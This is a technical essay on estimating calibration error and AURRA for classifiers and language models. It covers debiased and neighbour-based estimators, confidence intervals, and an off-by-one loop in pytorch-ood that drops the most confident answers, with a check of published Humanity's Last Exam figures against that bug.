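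| Confidence | True error | Apparent error, bins of 100 | Apparent error, bins of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0 | .030 | .009 |
| .12 | .02 | .036 | .022 |
| .15 | .05 | .058 | .051 |
| .20 | .10 | .104 | .100 |
| .90 | .80 | .801 | .800 |

With 100 images per bin, chance nearly doubles a calibration error of 2 percentage points but adds less than a tenth of a point to an error of 80. The correction therefore matters when comparing two nearly calibrated classifiers, but makes little difference for a model that is 90% confident and 10% accurate.

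Chance could also account for part of the ImageNet error. For a calibrated model with 64.3% accuracy, the average of $p(1-p)$ is at most .643 × .357 = .230. Chance alone could therefore produce an RMS error of up to .012 with 15 bins of 1,667 images, and up to .030 with 100 bins of 250. If 100 bins gave an uncorrected RMS error of .04, subtracting the largest possible chance part from the squared error would leave an RMS error of .026. The same correction would lower the 15-bin figure from .02 to .016. The finer bins would still reveal error that the 15 bins hid, but less than the uncorrected figures suggest. Bootstrap intervals don't show this problem, because resampling treats chance gaps in the data as real.

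*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations modelled on a real image classifier. The binned error on a finite test set could be too high or too low, and adding bins didn't always make it more accurate. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. This is a problem for research on recalibration, which tries to produce such models and uses the binned error to judge success.

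### Subtracting the chance part

Since the size of the chance part is known, it can be estimated and removed. Let bin $j$ have $m_j$ answers, mean confidence $s_j$ and accuracy $\hat y_j$. The debiased estimate of the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{m_j}{n}\left[(s_j - \hat y_j)^2 - \frac{\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)}{m_j - 1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the plug-in estimate. The second estimates the variance of the bin's accuracy. It divides by $m_j - 1$ to correct exactly for $\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$ being slightly smaller on average than $q_j(1-q_j)$, where $q_j$ is the true accuracy. The estimator comes from meteorology, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it in 2012.

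If 74 of the 100 answers in a bin with confidence .80 are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is .0036. Subtracting the correction, .74 × .26 / 99 = .0019, leaves .0017, so the bin's estimated gap falls from .060 to .041. If 78 are right, the squared gap is .0004 and the correction is .0017, which leaves −.0013.

The total over all bins can be negative too. For the six answers in three bins, the uncorrected squared error was .083, and the corrected one is −.0006. A true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average for a perfectly calibrated model has to fall below 0 some of the time. Reporting an RMS error then requires replacing the negative value with 0 before taking the root. Doing this before averaging over several tests brings back some of the upward bias, so it is better to average the squared errors first and replace the average with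 0 if it is negative.

Kumar and colleagues worked out how many answers each estimate needs to get within 50% of a true squared error $E^2$ with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the plug-in estimate needs on the order of $B/E^2$ answers, and the debiased estimate needs on the order of $\sqrt{B}/E^2$. In the plug-in estimate, each bin adds a positive bias of order $1/n$, so the total bias is of order $B/n$. After debiasing, the error left in each bin is roughly as likely to be positive as negative, so the errors partly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{B}/n$.

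For 100 bins, the two orders differ by a factor of ten. With true accuracies near .5 and an RMS error of .02, the plug-in estimate's upward bias alone exceeds half the true squared error until the test has about 125,000 answers. These results assume that no bin holds too small a share of the data, which equal-count bins approximately ensure. They also apply only to the binned error, since the correction does not account for gaps that cancel inside a bin.

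Kumar and colleagues then compared the two estimators on CIFAR-10. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate a VGG16 classifier separately for each of the ten classes, with 10 or 100 possible confidence values per class. They treated the other 7,000 images as the whole population and the squared calibration error measured on them as the true value. They drew smaller samples from these images with replacement and applied both estimators, repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size.

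The debiased estimates were closer to the truth on average, especially for small samples and for 100 bins. With 10 bins the comparison was less clear, though the debiased estimator avoided the largest errors. In another experiment, the classifier's calibration error had to be below .015, judged by an upper confidence bound. The debiased estimate allowed 100 bins, while the plug-in estimate allowed only 15, and the 15-bin classifier had a 13% higher Brier score. Overestimating calibration error can thus lead someone to choose a worse model.

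Expected calibration error has the same upward bias, because absolute values can't cancel, but correcting it is less simple. Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by drawing simulated bin accuracies from a normal distribution. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains the bias for medical risk models, where researchers usually fit a smooth calibration curve instead of using bins. Estimated gaps scatter around the true gap, and taking absolute values makes the negative estimates positive, which raises the average. The effect is smaller when the true gap is farther from zero. In the paper's illustration, a true gap of .010 appears as .025 on average, while one of .045 appears as .047.

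The bias is largest when the true gap is zero, where it equals about 0.8 of the standard error. A correction that uses the estimated gap in place of the true one therefore tends to subtract too little when the bias is largest. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead look for a single factor that shrinks the whole curve of gaps, so that the shrunken gaps plus chance would produce the observed average. In their simulations this method removed the most bias, though it could slightly increase the typical error when there was little bias to remove. They are particularly concerned about comparisons between patient groups, because a model that is equally well calibrated for two groups will tend to look worse for the smaller one, which could be mistaken for unfairness.

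### How many bins to use

More bins reduce cancellation but increase the effect of chance, so each test has a number of bins that gives the least bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that this number grows with the size of the test. It also depends on the distribution of confidences and on how accuracy varies with confidence, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

To compare methods, they needed models whose true calibration error they knew. They fitted smooth curves to the distribution of confidences and to the relation between confidence and accuracy in the outputs of ten image classifiers. The fitted curves define an artificial model with a known RMS calibration error, from which they drew 1,000 test sets for each setting.

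Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins throughout. The advantage was larger for the CIFAR classifiers, which assign very high confidence to most of their answers, than for the ImageNet classifiers, whose confidences are more spread out.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule, ECE-sweep, for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next as confidence rises. If accuracy falls between bins, the rule goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that a sensible model is right more often when it is more confident, so a drop probably means the bins have become so small that chance dominates.

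On the simulated classifiers, the average size of the bias was about 30% smaller with ECE-sweep than with the debiased estimator using 15 equal-count bins. The debiased estimator did better when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. Across the ten classifiers, ECE-sweep picked the same method as the fitted true error seven times, and the standard binned estimate did so three times.

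The assumption behind ECE-sweep is reasonable for these classifiers, but it fails for a model that tends to be less accurate when it is more confident, such as scorer D from the thousand questions. With two bins, D's accuracy falls from the lower bin to the upper one, so the rule goes back to a single bin, where D's estimated error is 0 instead of .350. A low ECE-sweep value should therefore be checked against AURRA or AUROC, which can show whether the ranking is reversed.

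Even a good estimator can't reliably detect small calibration errors from few answers. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to reliably detect an error of 2 points. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

### Intervals around the estimate

Because the estimates vary so much, it would help to publish an interval with each one. Researchers often compute this interval with the bootstrap. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) checked this method on simulated tests of 100 answers. For models with small errors, a nominal 90% bootstrap interval contained the true value much less than 90% of the time.

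Sun and colleagues base their own interval on a debiased estimator. For each answer, let $u = a - c$ be the outcome minus the confidence. A bin's squared gap is the square of its average $u$, which equals the average of $u_a u_b$ over all pairs of answers in the bin, including each answer paired with itself. The self-products are squares, so they are never negative, and they cause the upward bias. The debiased estimator leaves them out and averages only the products from pairs of different answers.

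This estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler problem, estimating the square of a mean $\theta$ from $n$ observations. The error in the squared sample mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $\theta$ is not 0, but like $1/n$ if it is. An interval designed for one case is wrong for the other, so they use a separate threshold to decide whether to include 0. They also adjust the interval so that it never contains negative values.

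The classifiers tested include DenseNet-40, a neural network for images. The table gives each estimated RMS calibration error in percentage points, with a 90% interval. Matrix scaling is a recalibration method with many more parameters than temperature scaling, and focal loss is an alternative training objective.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 20.35 (19.55 to 21.13) | 7.54 (6.69 to 8.30) |
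| Temperature scaling | 5.20 (4.26 to 5.99) | 1.05 (0 to 2.34) |
| Matrix scaling | 38.33 (37.52 to 39.12) | 1.23 (0 to 2.36) |
| Focal loss | 7.66 (6.80 to 8.43) | 1.19 (0 to 2.15) |

On CIFAR-100 the intervals are far enough apart to rank the methods, and matrix scaling makes calibration much worse. On CIFAR-10 all three methods clearly improve on no recalibration, but their intervals include 0 and overlap almost completely. A table without intervals would rank temperature scaling first, though there is no real evidence that it is better than the other two.

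The type of interval can also change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, the estimate was 4.52 points. The bootstrap interval of 2.97 to 11.30 suggests miscalibration, but the new interval of 0 to 8.27 doesn't.

Sun and colleagues also asked four language models to state their confidence on 100 business-ethics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The usual plug-in ECE with 20 bins was 37.26 points for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.92 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.02 for Qwen-3-8B and 7.20 for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated according to the new method. The other three may still be miscalibrated, since 100 questions are too few to detect any but large errors. But an ECE of 7 or 9 points on so few questions is weak evidence of miscalibration.

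The intervals require accuracy to vary smoothly with confidence, the number of bins to grow at a suitable rate with the size of the test set, and the test data to be independent of the training data. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of violating independence by adding training images to the test set of an overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier. The estimated error fell as they added more, and it was close to 0 on training images alone.

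### Comparing neighbours instead of bins

Chatterjee and Barber, adapting an earlier theorem, show that every estimator needs some assumption like the smoothness condition. Suppose a model's confidences can take every value in some interval around $c$. Then for any estimator and any test size, there are data distributions for which the average estimate misses the true squared calibration error by $c(1-c)/2$, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. At $c = .5$ that is .125. The bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, so collecting more data doesn't remove the problem.

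Two imaginary worlds show where the number comes from. In both, all confidences are very close to $c$ and no value ever occurs twice. In one world, every answer has probability $c$ of being right, so the model is calibrated. In the other, each confidence value is either always right or always wrong, and a random draw made in advance has made a fraction $c$ of the values always right. The squared error there is

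$$c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2 = c(1-c).$$

Someone who sees each confidence value only once can't tell these two worlds apart, because in both the outcomes look like coin tosses that come up "right" with probability $c$. Any estimator must therefore give the same average result in both. Since the true values are 0 and $c(1-c)$, that average must be off by at least $c(1-c)/2$ in one of them.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that uses only a few confidence values, such as a language model that always answers in multiples of .05. Each value recurs, so with enough answers one can directly measure the accuracy at that value. For classifiers with continuous outputs, the practical question is how weak an assumption is enough.

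Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins, rankECE. Sort the answers by confidence, let $a_i$ and $c_i$ be the outcome and confidence of the $i$-th, and multiply each answer's difference by that of its neighbour:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (a_i - c_i)(a_{i+1} - c_{i+1}).$$

If two independent answers had the same confidence, the expected product of their differences would be the squared gap at that confidence. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, so the average product should be close to the squared calibration error. The formula avoids the upward bias of the plug-in estimate because it never multiplies an answer's difference by itself.

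For the six answers, from lowest to highest confidence, the differences are −.40, −.50, .40, −.80, .10 and .05. The products of neighbouring differences add up to −.395, and dividing by 6 gives a rankECE of −.066. Like the debiased estimate, rankECE can be negative, and here it provides no evidence of miscalibration.

Chatterjee and Barber prove several properties of its expected value:

- It is never negative and never exceeds the true squared calibration error.
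- With at least four answers, it is 0 only for a perfectly calibrated model, whereas a binned error can be 0 for a badly miscalibrated one.
- It falls short of the true squared error by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the gap, meaning the sum of all its rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1.
- It is at least as large as the true binned squared error with $K$ bins, minus $4K/n$.

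The third property requires a weaker condition than smoothness. The gap may jump, as long as it doesn't move up and down too much in total. In one example, the gap alternates between +.2 and −.2 through 25 cycles, so the squared error is .04. Ten bins can detect at most .016 of it, because positive and negative gaps cancel inside them. On 10,000 answers, the expected rankECE is at least .038. Someone who knew about the 25 cycles could choose enough bins to detect them, but in practice nobody knows this in advance.

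The experiments compared rankECE with plug-in estimates using 10, $n^{1/3}$, $\sqrt{n}$ and $n/20$ bins. On simulated data, the average rankECE quickly approached the true value as the test set grew, even when accuracy went up and down many times. In those cases, the 10-bin estimate missed much of the error, and the estimate with $n/20$ bins stayed too high, as the chance formula predicts. The estimates with $n^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{n}$ bins eventually worked but needed more data.

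The results were similar for four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Chatterjee and Barber drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews from a set of 50,000 and used a debiased binned estimate on the full set as the reference. On average, rankECE was closest to this reference for all four models. Ten bins worked well for two models and poorly for the other two.

These comparisons favour rankECE more than they may seem to. Its competitors were all plug-in estimates, which are known to be biased upward, and the debiased estimator appeared only as the reference. The plots also average over 100 repetitions, so they show bias well but not how far off a single estimate might be.

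That second point matters because rankECE is noisy. It works like a debiased estimate with only two answers per bin, so it doesn't reduce noise by averaging many answers at similar confidences. Under Chatterjee and Barber's assumption-free guarantee, the estimate from 10,000 answers is within .031 of its expected value with 95% probability. That margin is in squared units, so it is far too wide for an RMS error of .02, whose square is .0004.

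Their limit theorem gives a more realistic figure. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, rankECE on 10,000 answers has a standard deviation of about .0018, so an estimate must correspond to an RMS error of about .055 to be significant at the 5% level. For a debiased estimate with ten bins, the standard deviation is about .00008 and the threshold is about .012, based on the limiting distribution in Sun and colleagues. The debiased estimate can therefore detect much smaller errors than rankECE can if the gap changes slowly with confidence, but it may miss the error altogether if the gap changes sign many times.

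## A published program for RMS calibration error and the answers it leaves out

A well-chosen estimator can still be coded incorrectly. *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* is a file in pytorch-ood, a Python library for detecting inputs that differ from a model's training data. It has functions for RMS calibration error and AURRA, with a credit to natural-adv-examples, the code repository of the ImageNet-A paper. The AURRA function follows the formula except in how it treats ties, but the calibration function leaves out the model's most confident answers.

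### What the function computes

With its default settings, the calibration function goes through these steps:

1. Sort the $n$ answers from least to most confident.
2. Cut the list into as many full blocks of 100 as fit.
3. Extend the last block to the end of the list, so that it also holds any remainder.
4. For every block except the last, square the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, multiply it by the block's share of all $n$ answers, and add it to a running total.
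5. Take the square root of the total.

The mistake is in step 4, where the loop runs over `range(len(bins) - 1)`. In Python, `range(25)` counts from 0 to 24, which already covers 25 blocks, so subtracting 1 drops the last one. That block holds the 100 to 199 answers with the highest confidence. The function still divides by all $n$ answers, so the remaining weights add up to less than 1.

If the last block has a share $f$ of the answers and a gap $G$, and the complete calculation would give $E$, the function returns

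$$\sqrt{E^2 - f\,G^2}.$$

The result therefore never exceeds the complete plug-in estimate, though it can still exceed the true error by chance. The function also has options for absolute gaps and for the largest gap, and both skip the same block.

How much this matters depends on the length of the test. The table is for a hypothetical model whose confidence is .50 too high in every block.

| Answers | Blocks | Answers left out | Share left out | Result (should be .500) |
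|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 100% | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 50% | .354 |
| 299 | 2 | 199 | 67% | .289 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10% | .474 |
| 2,499 | 24 | 199 | 8% | .480 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 100 | 4% | .490 |
| 7,500 | 75 | 100 | 1.3% | .497 |

The loss is tiny on the large test sets common in image classification, but serious on a few hundred answers. With 100 to 199 answers there is only one block, so the function returns 0 for any model, including one that is 90% confident and always wrong. With fewer than 100 there are no blocks, and the program stops with an error at step 3. The 0 is more harmful than the program's failure because readers could mistake it for perfect calibration.

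The size of the omitted block also jumps. The function leaves out 100 answers from a test with 2,500, but if one response fails and 2,499 remain, it leaves out 199.

The algorithm in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* doesn't have this problem. Nguyen and O'Connor form the same blocks but add up the squared gaps over all of them. They merge a short last block only if there is an earlier one, so a short test has one block. Changing the loop to `range(len(bins))` and using a single block for fewer than 100 answers would make the function match their algorithm.

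The omission lowers some models' errors more than others. On the thousand questions answered by scorers A to D, the function would lower B's error only from .359 to .358, because B's confidence nearly matches its accuracy on the easy questions it ranks first. D's error would fall from .350 to .332. In a worse case, a model is calibrated on 900 answers but gets only 59 right out of the 100 it gives with .99 confidence. Its RMS error is .126, but the function returns 0.

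The program leaves out the answers with the highest confidence, which are the ones a user would trust first. On a test of 2,500 questions, it omits the top 4% of answers, which carry about 17% of the total weight in AURRA but none in this calibration error.

### Which other programs might have the same loop

pytorch-ood's function belongs to a family of related code. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and found that this improved calibration when some of the test data was unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, trained classifiers on photographs mixed with fractals and other intricate pictures. They cite the 2018 paper for RMS calibration error, and Nguyen and O'Connor for the bins. Each paper has its own code repository.

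Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, cites "Hendrycks et al., 2022" for its implementation of RMS calibration error, which it uses with default settings. The citation is probably to PixMix, which appeared at a conference in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its own version of the exam, UK Government BEIS's *Humanity’s Last Exam*, lists a calibration metric called "cerr" but doesn't show the code.

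Of these programs, only pytorch-ood is confirmed to contain the loop. A credit or citation doesn't show that two programs have identical code, since someone may have introduced or corrected the mistake while copying. It is therefore still unknown whether the loop is in natural-adv-examples, the Outlier Exposure and PixMix repositories, the exam's own scoring script or the UK version.

### Testing the exam's published figures

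Published results can still give indirect evidence. If the bins cover every answer, the RMS error can't be below the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, however the bins are chosen. That gap is the error with a single bin, and splitting a bin never lowers the measured error.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives all the figures needed for this check for four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam. We calculated the last two columns, which are in percentage points. The last column shows what a constant gap would become if the top 4% of answers were missing, which multiplies the gap by √.96, or about .98.

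| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported RMS error | Gap | Gap × .98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 85.0 | 83.3 |

For o4-mini, o3-mini and o1, the reported error is about 2 to 2.6 points below the gap, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same answers. Rounding can explain at most about 1 point of that difference.

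The omitted block fits these figures fairly well. For o1, it predicts 83.3 against a reported 83. According to Scale Labs, the exam has 2,500 questions and 14% of them need a diagram, so o3-mini, which took only the questions without images, had about 2,150. The function would leave out about 150 of those, which gives a prediction of 79.7 against a reported 80. For o4-mini, the prediction is slightly too high, but rounding in its mean confidence could explain the difference.

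o3's figures don't break the rule outright. But they are possible only if the gap varies very little between blocks, with a standard deviation of about 5 points or less, and Han and colleagues describe o3's confidences as nearly uniform. Leaving out the top block would allow more variation, about 14 points if the block has 100 answers and a gap of 75.

This doesn't prove that the exam's script has the loop. Real gaps aren't constant, so the close match for o1 is partly luck. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy includes failed responses as wrong answers while the calibration error excludes them. That would require at least 10% of responses to be missing for o1 and o3-mini, and about 5% for o4-mini.

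Han and colleagues also published a baseline that gives a second test. They kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. If confidence is uniform and unrelated to being right, a model with accuracy $a$ has a squared error of

$$\int_0^1 (c-a)^2\,dc = \frac{(1-a)^3 + a^3}{3}.$$

If the top fraction $f$ is missing, the integral stops at $1-f$, and $(1-a)^3$ becomes $(1-f-a)^3$. The next table compares the resulting RMS errors with the reported baselines. It assumes 2,500 answers when 100 are missing and 2,499 when 199 are missing. For o3-mini, the corresponding totals are 2,100 and 2,199.

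| Model | All answers | Top 100 missing | Top 199 missing | Reported baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 35.5 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 43.0 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 46.6 | 42.8 | 39.5 | 42 |
| o1 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 44.5 | 45 |

The reported baselines are 4 to 6 points below the values for all answers. Chance can't explain this, because one random draw on a test of this length typically moves the result by less than a point. Leaving out exactly 100 of 2,500 answers explains about 3 points for each model. That is nearly the whole gap for o4-mini, but o3 and o1 would need an omitted block of roughly 165 to 199 answers. The function would leave out a block of that size if between one and a few dozen responses had failed.

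All four baselines lie in the range the loop allows. This is weaker evidence than an exact match would be, because the range is 3 points wide and nothing published shows how many answers went into each figure. But the baselines add evidence that doesn't depend on the models' own confidences, since the expected value follows from accuracy alone.

On GSM8K with a slightly changed prompt, Han and colleagues list o1 with a calibration error of 4, although its accuracy of 93.3% and mean confidence of 100% differ by 6.7 points. The omitted block can't explain this, because the function would leave out 173 of the 7,473 training problems they used, which would lower the gap only to 6.6. A misprint in the accuracy seems more likely, because their text describes accuracy as unaffected by the new prompt, and o1 had scored 96.4% before.

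### Answers with the same confidence

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that the usual formula for the area under the curve assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. Language models rarely meet that condition. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews and state its confidence. The model used only eight confidence values on the whole test and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested a model on images of bowel tissue and found only four distinct confidence values.

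Blocks of 100 arbitrarily split groups of answers with the same confidence. o1 gave nearly every GSM8K answer a confidence of 100% and got 96.4% right with the original prompt. The calibration error is 3.6 points if all those answers stay together, but the expected error rises to about 4.1 if they are split at random into blocks of 100, because some blocks will have 94 right answers and others 99.

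Blocks that follow the order of the file can cause much larger errors. Scorer A gave all thousand questions a confidence of .60, which is perfectly calibrated. If the file lists the 500 easy questions before the 500 hard ones and the sort keeps that order, every block has an accuracy of either .90 or .30. The complete calibration error is then .30 instead of 0. A's AURRA should be .600, but it is .808 with the easy questions first and .392 with the hard ones first. C and D have those same values, although A's confidences contain no information about which questions are hard.

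Both functions in pytorch-ood have this weakness. They don't specify a stable sort, which would keep tied answers in their file order, so the order of ties depends on the file and on the details of the sorting routine. *Elicitation format* warns about the same risk with image files, which are often arranged by some property of the images.

Answers with no confidence score can also end up in the top group. UK Government BEIS instructs its judge, the language model that marks the answers, to record a confidence of 100 if a response gives none. A response that breaks off early would then count as a fully confident mistake. In pytorch-ood, a missing value sorts to the end of the list, so the calibration function is likely to skip it. The AURRA function reverses the list and therefore ranks the same answer as the most confident.

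For calibration error, the best remedy is to put bin boundaries only between distinct confidence values, so that tied answers stay in the same bin. Averaging over random orders removes the effect of the file's order, but not the extra chance error from splitting a large group of tied answers into small bins.

For AURRA, averaging over tied orders works well, and it doesn't need simulation. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that can abstain, gives an exact formula for the error rate. In terms of accuracy, suppose a tied group has $g$ answers, $h$ of them right, and $t$ answers rank above it, $r$ of them right. After $j$ answers from the group, the expected accuracy is

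$$\frac{r + j\,h/g}{t + j}.$$

Using this in place of the observed accuracy at each step gives the average AURRA over all orders of the ties. Suppose the model with six answers had stated .9 for its top three and .5 for the other three. Its AURRA could range from .428 to .753, depending on the order of the ties. The formula gives .603.

Random shuffling gives approximately the same result. *Elicitation format* averaged over 200 shuffles, after finding that the mean stabilized by 20 shuffles but its interval took 100.

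### Joining the points between thresholds

Another approach is to put points on the curve only where the confidence changes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) made this change to an earlier program for the area under the risk-coverage curve. The earlier program had treated each tied answer as a separate decision, which added noise.

When a curve has few points, its area depends heavily on how they are joined. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared straight lines with steps, where accuracy stays at its current level until the next threshold. Their curves start, by convention, at an accuracy of 1 when the model answers nothing. They tested five sources of confidence for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Agreement among four repeated answers scored best with straight lines, with an area of .808, but worst with steps, at .683. The probability of the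 label, which has almost no ties, scored .723 with both methods.

Scorers A and C show where the inflation comes from.

| Scorer | Steps | Average over tied orders | Straight lines from accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .600 | .600 | .800 |
| C | .750 | .808 | .850 |

Drawing the curve with straight lines gives A an area of .800 when its confidence is constant, because the line from 1 down to .6 includes accuracies that A can't reach at any response rate. The 2022 paper reports a similar flaw in another program, where the error rate dropped to zero beyond the last threshold. In the revised version, the error rate stays at its value for the last threshold.

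Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which suit an operator who can only set a threshold. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next possible threshold rejected 39.7% for 98.7%. But an operator could reject some of the tied answers at random. Their figures imply 7 errors among the 140 answers between the two thresholds, so keeping 116 of them at random would give an expected accuracy of 98% while rejecting about 26% of all answers. Averaging over the possible orders of tied answers measures what this operator can achieve, so it seems the better default for AURRA. Steps are fairer if the application can't treat two answers with the same confidence differently.

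Merdjanovska and colleagues also reduced the number of ties by replacing each stated value, such as "95", with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630, and the stepwise area from .713 to .736. The method requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

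### What to report with the numbers

Most of these problems would be easy to spot if evaluators published a few more details:

- The bin rule and bin size, including what happens to a remainder. "Default settings" isn't enough, since a reader then has to find the right version of the right program. Han and colleagues drew their calibration curve with ten equal-width bins, which need not be the bins behind their RMS figures.
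- The number of answers in each calculation, and how many responses failed or had no confidence. Humanity's Last Exam has had 3,000, 2,700 and 2,500 questions at different times, and text-only models answer fewer.
- Mean confidence and accuracy on exactly the same answers, so that readers can check that the RMS error isn't below the gap.
- The treatment of ties, for both metrics, with the number of distinct confidence values.
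- The range of response rates and the way of joining points. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, had to compute the area twice because the original didn't state its range. The original gave the same area to a yes-or-no score and a more detailed one, which would make sense if the curve stopped at a response rate of 73.7%.
- An interval, and what it covers. The percentile interval in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* covers the random order of ties, not the choice of questions. Nguyen and O'Connor's interval for calibration error simulates new bin accuracies around the observed ones, which adds chance error a second time. That matters little with their bins of 5,000, but with bins of 100 and confidences near .5, the interval for a perfectly calibrated model would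 be centred on about .07.

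## ImageNet-A classifiers and the effect of accuracy on the area under the curve

AURRA depends heavily on accuracy, which was the same for all four scorers on the thousand questions but usually differs between real classifiers. ImageNet-A is an extreme example because it contains 7,500 photographs that classifiers at the time nearly always got wrong.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of animals and objects from iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, then chose by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, shortlisted 1,452 and kept 80. A related network, ResNeXt-50, correctly classified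 89.22% of ordinary test photographs of the same 200 classes, but only 1.31% of ImageNet-A.

Choosing pictures because a classifier gets them wrong also affects measured calibration. If someone tests a perfectly calibrated classifier only on pictures it gets wrong, its accuracy is 0 at every confidence level, and its calibration error is as large as its confidence. A high calibration error on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show that a classifier is badly calibrated on ordinary photographs.

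Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues tested calibration and the ability to abstain by comparing smaller and larger networks from three families, and networks with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation, a component that adjusts a network's internal features using information from the whole image. Larger size and Squeeze-and-Excitation both raised accuracy and AURRA and lowered calibration error. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* shows calibration error on an axis from 30% to 65% and AURRA on an axis from 0 to 20%, both as bars without printed values.

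Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to ResNeXt-101 raised its accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet-A and by less than 1 point on ordinary photographs. A gain of 10 points can improve both metrics even if the confidences don't change. A classifier with a mean confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 5% has an RMS calibration error of at least 45 points, and raising its accuracy to 15% lowers that minimum to 35. If its confidence is uninformative, its AURRA rises from .05 to .15. The more accurate classifiers in the plots scored better on both metrics, but the plots don't show that their confidence was more informative.

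These results are now out of date. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested recent image models that match each picture to written class names. PE-Core-L/14 classified 90.24% of ImageNet-A correctly, and SigLIP2 classified 85.56% correctly.

### The range of AURRA at a given accuracy

Let $a$ be the accuracy on a long test. If confidence is uninformative, accuracy is $a$ at every response rate, so the area is $a$. If every right answer outranks every wrong one, the calculation that gave the oracle .906 on the thousand questions becomes

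$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{s}\,ds = a(1 - \ln a).$$

If all the wrong answers come first, the area falls to its minimum, $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. The table applies these formulas to some published accuracies on ImageNet-A and to a hypothetical classifier with 96% accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AURRA, order reversed | AURRA, uninformative confidence | AURRA, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | .000 | .022 | .105 |
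| ResNet-101 | 4.72% | .001 | .047 | .191 |
| ResNet-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 8.55% | .004 | .086 | .296 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | .044 | .282 | .639 |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 90.24% | .675 | .902 | .995 |
| Hypothetical | 96% | .831 | .960 | .999 |

ResNet-50's area under the curve can't exceed .105, however good its confidence is. DeiT-base, the most accurate network in the original paper's table, would get .282 even if its confidence were random. DeiT-base and any other classifier that is right more than 10.5% of the time will therefore have a larger area than ResNet-50, unless they tend to be more confident when they are wrong.

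For ResNet-101 with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation, the ranges overlap, so ranking quality could determine which has the larger area. But the difference in accuracy alone would raise the area from .047 to .086. Ranking quality could also determine whether PE-Core-L/14 has a larger area than SigLIP2, whose range is .856 to .989 when confidence is no worse than random.

At accuracy $a$, the difference in AURRA between uninformative and perfect confidence is $-a \ln a$. It is largest, at .368, when accuracy is about 37%, so DeiT-base had nearly as much to gain from good confidence as any classifier can. At 96% accuracy the difference is only .039, but AURC, which is 1 minus AURRA, falls from .040 with uninformative confidence to .0008 with perfect confidence, a factor of about fifty. For very accurate models, AURC makes the differences easier to see.

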